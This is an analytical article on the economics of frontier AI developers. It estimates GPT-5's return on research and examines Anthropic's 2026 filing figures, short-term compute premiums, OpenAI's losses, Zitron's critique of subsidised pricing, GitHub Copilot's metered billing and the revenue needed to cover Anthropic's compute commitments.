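Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI tested the claim on GPT-5. They had no figures for GPT-5 alone, so they counted everything OpenAI sold between the launch of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and the launch of GPT-5.2 on December 11. They published their estimates in January 2026. In March, new information led them to raise their estimate of the cost of serving users.

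| GPT-5's four months as OpenAI's main model | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing to serve users | $4 billion |
| Staff who run and sell the models | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

After serving costs, OpenAI had a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of roughly 30%. After staff, marketing and office costs, but before research, it came close to breaking even. The team's central estimate of this second margin is minus 5%, with a range from minus 30% to 10%. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue, or $1.2 billion. The team left this out because the payment divides profits between two companies and has little bearing on what a model costs to run, but it is a real expense for OpenAI.

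Research spending was the larger problem. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research in the four months before it launched GPT-5, and the model earned back only about 40% of that. At a gross profit of about $450 million a month, earning back the full amount would have taken 11 months, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three.

All these figures are estimates from press reports, and the $5 billion is the hardest to defend. The team started counting in April 2025, just after OpenAI released its o3 model. This leaves out earlier work on reasoning models that GPT-5 relied on, so the true cost may have been higher. But some of the $5 billion paid for research that later models also use, and a fair accounting would charge part of it to those models.

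The team checked whether the result depended on stopping at GPT-5.2. After about three months of GPT-5.2 sales, the combined gross profit had reached about $4 billion, while development had cost at least $7 billion. Another three months of sales might have closed the gap, but only if development cost close to $7 billion. On this evidence, Altman's claim was false for GPT-5 while it was OpenAI's main model, but might have come true if the model had stayed competitive for about a year.

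Free ChatGPT users accounted for 40% to 50% of the computing OpenAI used to serve customers in 2025. Without them, OpenAI's gross margin would have been 60% to 67%. OpenAI could therefore earn a healthy margin on its paying customers and still be unable to cover its research costs.

### Anthropic's results in 2026

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives outsiders much better figures than they have for OpenAI. The company added its third-quarter results on November 2 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The compute figures below for the first two quarters are calculated from the nine-month total in Sacra's *Anthropic* and the 77.4% rise from the second quarter to the third in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

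| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.39 billion | $5.56 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Other operating costs | $3.01 billion | $5.02 billion | $7.66 billion |
| Operating result | –$1.67 billion | +$0.97 billion | –$0.57 billion |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | 72 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |

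In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). In the first half of 2026, it spent 55% of its revenue, as revenue had grown 14-fold while its compute bill had roughly quadrupled. Anthropic attributes the improvement to having committed to much of its capacity in advance, at a cost that did not rise with demand.

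That advantage weakened in the third quarter, when the bill rose by 77% and revenue by 47%. Anthropic blames its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. So the charges account for the switch from profit to loss, unless the second quarter included similar ones.

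The effect of compute is easier to see in Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this margin fell from 19% to 15%. Adjusted profit still rose slightly, from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. Compute costs rose by 10 cents per dollar of revenue, but the margin fell by only four points because the company's other costs grew much more slowly than its sales.

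In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) forecast in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* that Anthropic would make a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. Its operating result fell short of that forecast, but its adjusted result beat it.

Anthropic's net loss is far larger, but it is a poor measure of how the business is doing. The company lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter and $104 billion over nine months, but $94 billion of the nine-month loss is an accounting adjustment, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic has raised money by selling notes that convert into shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. No cash leaves the company, although its other shareholders end up owning a smaller part of it.

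Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls Anthropic profitable and cites positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over nine months. These figures show that Anthropic can pay its current bills from its sales, but cash flow tends to overstate profit for a company that pays its staff partly in shares.

### The $5 billion of short-term compute

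Anthropic says its third-quarter compute included $5.0 billion under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. The $5.0 billion is probably the full cost of the short-term compute, though some headlines make it sound like an extra cost. If it were only the premium over long-term prices, the comparable compute would itself have cost several billion more, leaving little of the $9.86 billion for anything else. Nor could it all be new spending unless other compute spending fell, because Anthropic's total compute bill rose by only $4.3 billion.

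The $5.0 billion is most likely everything Anthropic paid for short-term compute in the quarter. SpaceX's accounts show that one unnamed customer paid it $5.03 billion in the same three months, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors notes that neither company's filing connects the two amounts, so the match is strong but circumstantial evidence. If the $5.0 billion is the full short-term total, about half of Anthropic's compute spending was short-term and the other $4.9 billion went to longer contracts.

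Anthropic has not disclosed the premium itself. The next table shows how much it would have added to the bill at different rates.

| Extra price of short-term compute | Added cost in the quarter | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.0 billion | 6% |
| 50% | $1.7 billion | 10% |
| 100% | $2.5 billion | 15% |

The ten-cent rise in compute spending per dollar of revenue allows a rough estimate of the premium on short-term compute. Price cuts of about $600 million explain around two cents of the rise, because they lowered revenue without lowering the cost of compute. A short-term price about 40% above the long-term price would explain the other eight. The true premium may be higher, since Anthropic says it was also getting more efficient during the quarter. It may be lower if the company rented chips it wasn't yet fully using, or did more research.

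A 40% premium would not be surprising, because Anthropic signed many of its long contracts before chip rents rose and needed the extra chips in the months when rents climbed fastest. If it had paid its long-term price for all its compute, its adjusted margin would have been about 23% instead of 15%.

Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity in data centres dedicated to its own use, but its spending will rise first. From December, it will pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as it spent on all its compute in the third quarter. If the rest of its compute still cost $4.9 billion, the total in the first quarter of 2027 would be $14.2 billion. To keep compute at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, revenue would have to reach about $24 billion. That requires growth of 20% a quarter for two quarters, less than half the third quarter's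 rate. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was already running at about $80 billion a year, or $20 billion a quarter, by the end of October. But Anthropic will probably need more long-term compute as well, so the revenue required is likely to be higher.

### What the 85% margin leaves out

Days after Anthropic's first filing, Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, cited an 85% margin, which seems inconsistent with spending more than half of revenue on compute. Both can be true if the 85% is a gross margin on serving customers, before research costs. Figures from the same filing suggest that it is. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of this compute served customers. That is less than $3 billion on revenue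 of $16.3 billion, which gives a margin of at least 82%.

With an 85% margin, $100 of first-half revenue divides up roughly like this:

| Use of $100 of revenue, first half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compute to serve customers | $15 |
| Other compute, mainly research and training | $40 |
| Salaries, share-based pay, sales and everything else | $49 |
| Operating loss | –$4 |

The margin in the third quarter may have been lower. Anthropic says it rents short-term compute when demand is high, which suggests it needed at least some of the expensive chips for customers. If all $5.0 billion had gone on serving customers, the margin could have been at most 71%. But a developer can move chips between customers and research, so whether the expensive chips count as customer or research costs depends partly on bookkeeping.

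Even a margin of 71% would be far above the 40% that Anthropic expected for 2025. Epoch AI uses that projection to estimate that the company earned $4.5 billion in revenue that year and spent $2.7 billion on serving customers and $4.1 billion on training. The cost of serving customers fell from about 60 cents per dollar of revenue to about 15. The two margins may not cover exactly the same costs, but a change in definitions is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

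Applying a version of the GPT-5 test to Anthropic with these figures gives a result that fits Amodei's claim much better. At an 85% margin, the company earned a gross profit of about $13.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than three times what it spent on training in all of 2025. A stricter test treats all of its 2025 expenses other than serving costs as development spending, about $7 billion. The gross profit is still nearly twice that, close to the return of 2 in the invented example. Anthropic reported a loss for the half-year partly because it was already paying for its next models.

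The gross profit in this comparison doesn't deduct the costs of sales staff and other overheads, so it somewhat overstates Anthropic's return. That return was also measured over six months in which revenue grew faster than at almost any company in history, so it may not last.

A model with a high serving margin also earns back its development cost sooner. The example in the table is again GPT-5, which followed $5 billion of research and brought in about $1.5 billion a month.

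| Serving margin | Months needed to earn back $5 billion |
|---|---|
| 30% | 11 |
| 60% | 6 |
| 85% | 4 |

At Anthropic's margin, GPT-5 would have just about repaid its research in the four months it had.

Training belongs in any calculation of whether an AI developer makes money, because it is more like an airline's regular spending on new planes than a one-off investment. Some investors do treat it as one-off, and think a developer could become very profitable by cutting it back. In theory, Anthropic could stop all research and keep most of the $40. But more than 80% of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to Azhar (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, and customers would start to leave as soon as a rival had something better.

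A developer could still spend a smaller share of its revenue on research without stopping it. If Anthropic's revenue doubled while its research budget stayed the same, the $40 would become $20. Competition makes this difficult, because a developer that holds its budget flat while its rivals double theirs may lose its lead. The cost of research in each period depends more on what rivals spend than on the price of chips, so cheaper compute may lead developers to train larger models for the same money.

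### OpenAI's third quarter

OpenAI is not publicly traded, and its results come from documents it gave investors. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second. Revenue grew from about $6.7 billion to $10 billion, so the adjusted operating margin improved from minus 150% to minus 109%.

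The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay. With that included, OpenAI lost $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. It may have used up more or less cash than that.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | About +$2.5 billion | –$10.9 billion |
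| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | –109% |
| Growth in adjusted costs | About 54% | About 24% |

OpenAI's adjusted loss grew in dollars even as its margin improved, because revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the two quarters while adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion. If both kept growing at the third quarter's rates, revenue would overtake costs in about a year, but few companies of this size keep growing by half every quarter. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the *Journal*'s judgement that the company "remains far off from profitability".

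Free users account for part of the difference. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, and OpenAI has a little over 100 million paying users, so roughly nine in ten pay nothing. Free users cost the company about $4 billion to serve in 2025, or 30% of that year's revenue. If serving them still cost 30% of revenue in the third quarter, they accounted for about $3 billion of that quarter's loss. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company has begun to earn money from them through advertising, which was on course in August to bring in $1 billion a year. Some free users also become subscribers, so OpenAI would not save the full $3 billion by turning them away.

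Anthropic depends much less on consumers than OpenAI does. It earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers who pay by usage, so it loses less to heavy users on flat subscriptions. OpenAI is moving in this direction. Its business sales doubled in the third quarter and now make up about half of its revenue.

Research and training probably explain more of the loss. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on compute, or 63% of its revenue. Anthropic's spending on research and development compute was equal to 91% of its revenue in 2025 and about 40% in the first half of 2026. The share fell because revenue grew, not because Anthropic cut research. Its revenue in the third quarter was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, while OpenAI's was 2.6 times.

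The companies also count revenue differently. When a cloud company sells Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, whereas in some channels OpenAI counts only its own share, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). If a customer paid $100 through a cloud company that kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue and $20 in costs, while OpenAI would report $80 in revenue. The profit would be the same, but Anthropic would look larger and its margin would look thinner. If Anthropic's method raised OpenAI's quarterly revenue to $12 billion, OpenAI's loss would still be $10.9 billion and its margin would be minus 91%. The difference in accounting therefore makes the revenue gap look wider than it is but doesn't explain any of the profit gap.

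Annualised revenue figures, which scale up a recent month or so to a full year, require more caution than either company's quarterly results. In October, OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

### What a change in compute prices would do

Compute was 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, so the company's margin moves by a little over half of any change in the price of compute:

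*Margin points lost = compute as a share of revenue × rise in price × share of compute that reprices*

If Anthropic's compute had all been priced 20% higher, the company would have paid another $1.97 billion, or 11.6% of revenue. Its adjusted margin would have fallen from 15% to about 3%, and a 26% rise in compute prices would have eliminated it. A 20% fall would have raised the margin to about 27%. These figures assume Anthropic doesn't change its prices or use fewer chips.

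OpenAI was more exposed when Sevilla and colleagues last estimated its costs. It spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025 and had revenue of $13.1 billion, so a 20% rise in compute prices would have cut its margin by 26 percentage points.

Anthropic would gain less from cheaper serving than from cheaper chips. It spent about 15% of its revenue on serving customers in the first half of the year, so software that halved the computing needed for each token would add at most 7 or 8 percentage points to its margin, and competition would probably force it to pass some of that on to customers. Lower chip rents would also reduce the cost of research, which uses more than twice as much compute as serving. Anthropic has therefore already gained most of what it can from the rapid decline in the cost of a token. The remaining savings are in research, where developers tend to spend whatever they save.

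Cheaper compute is unlikely to make OpenAI profitable without much more revenue. Its adjusted costs in the third quarter were $20.9 billion. Even if all of that had been spent on compute, compute prices would have had to fall by 52% for the company to break even. Some of it went to salaries and marketing, so prices would have had to fall further.

Long contracts delay the effect of a price rise. Anthropic's longest include a commitment to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years and a supply of Google chips from 2027 to 2031, according to inter.capital. Its SpaceX contract runs to May 2029, but a 90-day exit clause applies from early 2027. SpaceX can then threaten to leave to get a higher price if rents rise, and Anthropic can do the same to get a lower one if they fall. In practice, the price of that compute follows the market after a few months.

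The table shows how much a lasting 20% rise in rents would cost Anthropic if its revenue and compute use stayed at third-quarter levels. It assumes that the $5.0 billion of short-term compute reprices almost at once, and that the other $4.9 billion is under five-year fixed-price contracts, a fifth of which expire each year.

| Time after the rise | Share of compute at the new price | Margin points lost |
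|---|---|---|
| A few months | 51% | 5.9 |
| One year | 61% | 7.0 |
| Three years | 80% | 9.3 |
| Five years | 100% | 11.6 |

Contracts halve the immediate damage in this example. With no short-term compute at all, the loss after one year would be only 2.3 points.

Growth undoes much of this protection, because a contract covers only the capacity a developer has already bought. If *t* years have passed since the rise, contracts last *L* years and the developer now uses *G* times as much compute as before, then:

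*Share at the new price = 1 − (1 − t ÷ L) ÷ G*

A developer with only five-year contracts and no growth pays the new price for 20% of its compute after a year. If its use doubles in that year, it pays the new price for 60%, and if its use quadruples, for 80%. Anthropic spent 4.3 times as much on compute in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025, so it had added most of the compute it was using by the autumn recently.

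A developer can avoid this by contracting years ahead for capacity that does not yet exist, as Anthropic has done. Its compute commitments total $900.9 billion and run to 2045, with half due after 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). But committing to spend a certain sum with a cloud company doesn't by itself fix the price of a chip-hour. Anthropic's commitment to AMD still depends on agreeing "certain pricing, financing and other purchase and capacity terms". Anthropic also warns that suppliers who cannot raise money may deliver late or seek a higher price. These contracts therefore protect a developer better against a chip shortage than against high prices.

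Fixed contracts also make a fall in sales more dangerous than a rise in rents. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) focuses on this risk. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been 20% lower and its costs the same, its adjusted profit of $2.5 billion would have become a loss of about $850 million. Its margin would have fallen by 21 percentage points, nearly twice as much as if the price of all its compute had risen by 20%.

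## Are there enough customers able to pay the full cost?

Anthropic will need an average of about $180 billion a year in revenue through 2030 to pay for the computing it has committed to buy. That assumes compute keeps taking the same share of revenue as in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's sales were running at $68 billion a year. Thousands of businesses already spend heavily on AI, and most seem to have kept spending when sellers began charging by use. It is much less certain that these and similar businesses will spend nearly three times as much.

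### Zitron's argument

In *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense* (April 2026), the technology writer Ed Zitron argues that AI companies sold their products below cost and that customers will leave once they have to pay the real price. He starts with the flat monthly subscription, which works for a gym because the gym knows roughly what a member costs. The costs of AI subscribers can differ enormously, since one may ask the occasional question while another has the model rewrite a whole program. He estimates that subscribers could use $8 to $13.50 of tokens for every dollar they paid.

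Zitron thinks sellers did this on purpose, hoping to create habits that would survive a price rise and expecting tokens to get cheaper in the meantime. He says they were wrong on both counts, because newer models use so many more tokens that the work costs more than before. Sellers therefore have to start charging by use, and customers discover what each task costs. They also have to pay again when they retry after a useless answer, which subscribers can do at no extra charge. Zitron expects companies to cut back once their investors ask what all the tokens achieved.

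Zitron had already ruled out metered billing as a solution in September 2025, in *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI*. He argued that coding agents need so much computing to be useful that neither individuals nor businesses could afford it.

The argument also applies to data centres. Zitron says OpenAI and Anthropic account for half of the AI data-centre capacity under construction, and both have relied on investors to pay their bills. If customers leave and investors stop funding the two firms, cloud companies lose their two largest tenants.

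### Serving cost, full cost and list price

Zitron values subscribers' use at list prices, which are what a customer would pay to buy the same tokens directly. Serving those tokens can cost the developer far less. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, tokens with a list price of $8 cost Anthropic about $1.18 to serve, and $13.50 of tokens cost about $1.99. The heaviest subscribers probably did cost more than they paid, but Anthropic lost between 18 cents and a dollar on each dollar they paid, not the $7 or more that list prices imply.

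Zitron's description would have been much more accurate a year earlier. Anthropic's serving costs rose 135% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so they must have been about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of only $1.16 billion for that period. Anthropic was therefore spending about 88 cents of every dollar of revenue on serving customers, and $8 of tokens would have cost it about $7.

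For some sellers, the list price of tokens is their actual cost. Cursor, a coding tool, relied largely on other developers' models and had to buy tokens from them. Its gross margin was minus 23% in January 2026, excluding users who paid nothing. List price also matters to a developer whose chips are fully booked, because each token it serves to a subscriber is one it cannot sell to someone else at list price.

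A price can cover the serving cost several times over without covering the full cost. Anthropic's running costs, including research and training, came to $104 for every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026, not counting the return its investors expect. So Zitron overstates what a heavy user costs to serve, but he is right that low subscription prices leave somebody else to pay for the research.

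### GitHub's switch to metered billing

Copilot, a coding assistant, provides the best test so far of how customers react when they are charged for what they use. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that owns Copilot, announced in April 2026 that it would charge by token use from June 1. Until then, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same. Subscription prices did not change, but a $10 plan now bought $10 of tokens at list prices, and users had to pay for anything beyond that. GitHub also stopped letting users who had spent their allowance continue with a cheaper model.

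Heavy users faced a steep price rise. One calculated that a single request used about $11 of tokens under the old system, which allowed 300 requests a month. Ars Technica (2026) reported that some people used up a month's credits in less than a day. The change affected 4.7 million paying subscribers, according to Notebookcheck.

Losing heavy users can leave a seller better off. Suppose a developer has 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. At list prices, ninety of them each use $10 of tokens a month and the other ten each use $300. Serving the tokens costs the developer 30% of their list price. The developer then starts to charge by use, with a minimum monthly bill of $20 that covers the first $20 of tokens.

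| | Monthly revenue | Serving cost | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat price | $2,000 | $1,170 | $830 |
| Metered, nobody leaves | $4,800 | $1,170 | $3,630 |
| Metered, half the heavy users leave | $3,300 | $720 | $2,580 |
| Metered, all the heavy users leave | $1,800 | $270 | $1,530 |

The flat plan leaves the developer $830 a month to put towards research and overheads, even though subscribers pay $2,000 for tokens worth $3,900 at list prices. After the change, the developer has more left over even if all ten heavy users leave. A reseller that pays list price for its tokens would lose $1,900 a month on the flat plan, so it has a stronger reason to switch.

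GitHub's heavy users do not seem to have left in large numbers. Its chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, told staff in late June that it had been the company's best month ever and that use had surged since Copilot switched to usage-based billing, according to IT之家's *Copilot切换按量计费拉动需求，6月GitHub创史上最佳月度业绩* (2026). He gave no figures, but GitHub was so short of computing capacity that it turned to Amazon, Microsoft's largest cloud rival, after dozens of major outages in 2026.

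Microsoft's results for July to September offer similar evidence, though it is weaker than it first appears. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers' use of credits on GitHub's agent features more than doubled, but using more credits does not necessarily mean paying more. From June to August, GitHub gave existing Business customers $30 of credits a month for each user instead of $19, and Enterprise customers $70 instead of $39, so some of the extra use cost them nothing. GitHub also introduced credits only on June 1. If the report compares July to September with the whole previous quarter, it compares three months of credits with one, and the total could have doubled even if monthly use fell by as much as a third.

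A firmer answer should come from the last quarter of 2026, the first without the free credits. GitHub (2026) also let companies set a spending limit for each user, so managers who think the bills are too high can now easily cut them. Microsoft is also extending metered billing beyond programmers. On December 1 it became the default for eligible services in Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, which is aimed at small and medium-sized companies. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects office workers to adopt it more slowly than programmers did.

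### Companies that watched their bills

According to Zitron, Uber's chief technology officer said the company spent its entire 2026 AI budget within a few months. That means employees used far more AI than managers had planned for, but it doesn't establish whether the work was worth the money.

Other large companies discouraged wasteful use. Amazon and Meta ended leaderboards that ranked employees by their use of AI. Such leaderboards reward people for using tokens whether or not they produce anything, so ending them removes some of the least valuable demand. Microsoft cancelled Claude Code subscriptions, but it sells a competing product, so it had a reason to cancel unrelated to price.

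Many customers looked for cheaper tokens instead of giving up on AI. Microsoft says 90% of Copilot queries now use an automatic mode that picks a model based on quality, speed and cost. Among businesses on Ramp, the heaviest spenders cut back in August but spent a record amount in October, while the average price of a token kept falling. Zitron expected prices to rise and customers to leave. So far customers have mostly stayed, but sellers haven't been able to charge them more per token.

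Whether a customer can afford AI depends on the value of the work. Until early April 2026, Anthropic's developer guide put the average cost of Claude Code at $6 per developer per day. It later put the figure at about $13 for each day of active use, or $150 to $250 a month, with nine in ten developers spending less than $30 a day. Zitron applies the $30 to every working day and gets $75,600 a year for a team of ten. At $200 a month each, the team would pay $24,000 a year.

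Suppose a developer costs an employer $12,500 a month for 160 hours of work. At $200 a month, Claude Code pays for itself if it saves the developer 2.6 hours a month. Goldman Sachs has suggested that some companies spend as much as 10% of their staff costs on tokens, and at that level the tool would have to save 16 hours a month to break even. A working tool can easily save 2.6 hours, but saving 16 requires a substantial change in how much a team gets done. The saved hours are also worth money only if the team uses them for something valuable.

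Direct evidence of that value is thin. Zitron says researchers have struggled to find a return on AI spending. The reported successes tend to be gains in speed. Sacra reports that PwC, which sells Claude-based services to its own clients, shortened an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. That could save a lot of money or very little, depending on how much of the ten weeks people had spent working rather than waiting.

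### Who pays Anthropic

Businesses are nevertheless paying. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, up from 950 a year earlier. They provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue. Rijo also gives the number of customers above two higher spending thresholds, so we can roughly group them by how much they spent.

| Spending in the past year | Approximate number of customers |
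|---|---|
| More than $10 million | 250 |
| $1 million to $10 million | 1,650 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 10,000 |
| Less than $100,000 | 40 million |

The large customers spent an average of $2.2 million each. The 40 million small ones, most of them presumably individual subscribers, spent about $230.

Existing customers also raised their spending quickly. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that the group of customers it had a year ago now spends about nine times as much, counting those who left as zero. Total quarterly revenue grew about 12-fold over the same year. If both figures cover the same months, customers who were already buying a year ago account for nearly three-quarters of today's revenue.

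That is strong evidence against the idea that businesses try AI and then abandon it. It is weaker evidence about future spending, because many of those customers were only experimenting a year ago. A company could easily raise its spending from $10,000 to $90,000, but one that already spends $10 million would need a very good reason to spend $90 million.

Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September it had $13.8 billion of signed business still to deliver, up from $10.8 billion in June. Its own commitments to suppliers are about 65 times as large as the September figure. Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which makes its revenue more secure but reduces what it earns per token.

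Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half if they were the same five. They paid an average of roughly $710 million each in the third quarter, or 4% of revenue, and none accounted for more than 10% of revenue over the nine months. Losing one of them would hurt Anthropic, but the company could survive it.

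Large buyers have reasons to go elsewhere, especially when Anthropic competes with them. The legal-software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a contract-review product. Cursor has built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic may also have to turn some customers away. It estimates that customers who break its rules or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of nine-month revenue, about $2 billion.

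### Customers with investors' money

Some of the demand for AI comes from companies that pay for it with money raised from investors. Zitron reported in September 2025 that Cursor, then Anthropic's largest customer, was sending all its revenue to Anthropic, which left nothing for salaries. Perplexity, an AI search company, spent 164% of its 2024 revenue on Amazon's cloud, Anthropic and OpenAI.

The AI market can look larger than it is when investors subsidize start-ups and several companies count the same money as revenue. Suppose customers pay a start-up $100. The start-up adds $20 from investors and pays an AI developer $120, and the developer pays a cloud company $100. Together the three companies report $320 of revenue, but only $100 came from the start-up's customers. If the investors stop contributing, the start-up has to raise its prices or buy fewer tokens.

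Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of its revenue comes from start-ups living on investors' money. Even if its five largest customers were all start-ups of this kind, nearly four-fifths of third-quarter revenue came from other customers. The start-ups' true share could be lower than a fifth, because some of the five may not belong in this group, or higher, because the remaining customers no doubt include other start-ups. Start-ups can also stop depending on investors without going bankrupt. Cursor's margin reportedly turned positive in 2026, before SpaceX agreed to take it over.

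Cloud companies also fund their own biggest customers. In the first seven months of 2026, Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $30 billion more, while Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic and $50 billion into OpenAI. *The AI Demand Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) concludes that much of the cloud companies' growth is their own money coming back to them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related criticism of his rivals in October, saying that selling a lot of capacity to about four customers is "not a business".

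The criticism fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic. Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, so its customers paid enough to cover its cloud bills for that period. OpenAI's customers did not pay enough to cover its cloud bills. Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI between July and September, about as much as OpenAI earned from all its customers in that period.

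In early November, *Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026) argued that investors were reaching their limit. OpenAI had sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion. Investors were also pressing Anthropic to list its shares at a lower price than it had hoped.

OpenAI was not about to run out of money, though. By Zitron's own account, it had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March and has since received $35 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from SoftBank. The new $11 billion brings the total to $149 billion. Its adjusted losses for the second and third quarters combined were $21 billion. If its cash spending is close to those losses, OpenAI could keep spending at the third quarter's rate for nearly three years.

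Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, the most any company has raised in an initial share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors have become pickier about price but are still investing. The new money will give both companies time to find the additional customers they still need.

### Subscribers and advertising

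Consumers are unlikely to cover much of the full cost. Anthropic earned $6.9 billion from subscriptions, including those bought by businesses, in the first nine months of 2026, or 21% of its revenue. It would need 750 million subscribers on its standard $20-a-month plan to collect $180 billion a year. OpenAI, which has a much larger consumer business, has a little over 100 million subscribers. If they paid between $8 and $20 a month, they would bring in $10 billion to $24 billion a year.

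More expensive plans help, because a few people will pay $100 or $200 a month for higher limits. But those people also use the most tokens, so serving them takes up more of the extra revenue.

Advertising lets a company earn money from people who will never subscribe. In August, OpenAI's advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, or about a dollar for each free user. If free users still cost about $12 billion a year to serve, as the earlier estimate of $3 billion a quarter implies, advertising would have to grow 12-fold to cover that cost. That growth is possible for a product with a billion users, but it would leave nothing for research, so most of the money for frontier AI has to come from businesses.

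### The revenue Anthropic needs

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion in its November 2 filing, within 1% of the $900.9 billion total given earlier. It expects to incur about $447.5 billion of this before 2031. Spread over the four and a quarter years from the end of September 2026, that is about $105 billion a year. Compute took 58% of revenue in the third quarter, so:

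*Revenue needed = yearly compute bill ÷ compute's share of revenue = $105 billion ÷ 0.58 = about $182 billion a year*

Some of these commitments, including those to SpaceX and AMD, are conditional. Tully found that 70% of the $630 billion in infrastructure contracts in Anthropic's October filing were non-cancellable. The last column of the table applies that share to the payments due before 2031, although the non-cancellable contracts may not be spread evenly over time.

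| Compute as a share of revenue | Revenue needed for all commitments | Revenue needed for 70% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 48%, as in the second quarter | $219 billion | $154 billion |
| 58%, as in the third quarter | $182 billion | $127 billion |
| 67%, the most that avoids a loss | $157 billion | $110 billion |

The bottom row assumes that Anthropic's other costs stay at 33% of revenue, their third-quarter level excluding the donation charges. If Anthropic held those costs down while its sales grew, it could afford to spend more than 67% of revenue on compute. Even the lowest figure in the table, $110 billion, is 62% above the third-quarter pace. The requirement could be higher than the table shows, because Anthropic may need to buy more compute than it has already ordered.

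An average of $182 billion a year adds up to $772 billion of revenue over 17 quarters. Anthropic would reach that total if its revenue grew by about 10% every quarter from the third quarter's $17 billion, and it would finish 2030 with revenue of roughly $350 billion a year. Its revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, so 10% looks modest by comparison, but sustaining that rate for four years would be extraordinary for a company of this size.

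In the first year, the 12 months to September 2027, Anthropic owes $69.8 billion for compute, 77% more than its annualized third-quarter compute spending. If compute takes 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need $120 billion in revenue that year, compared with the annual pace of $80 billion that Sacra estimated for late October.

In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) sees the third-quarter slowdown as the main open question. Anthropic can easily pay for its compute if growth picks up again, but demand for products such as Claude Code may be approaching its limit.

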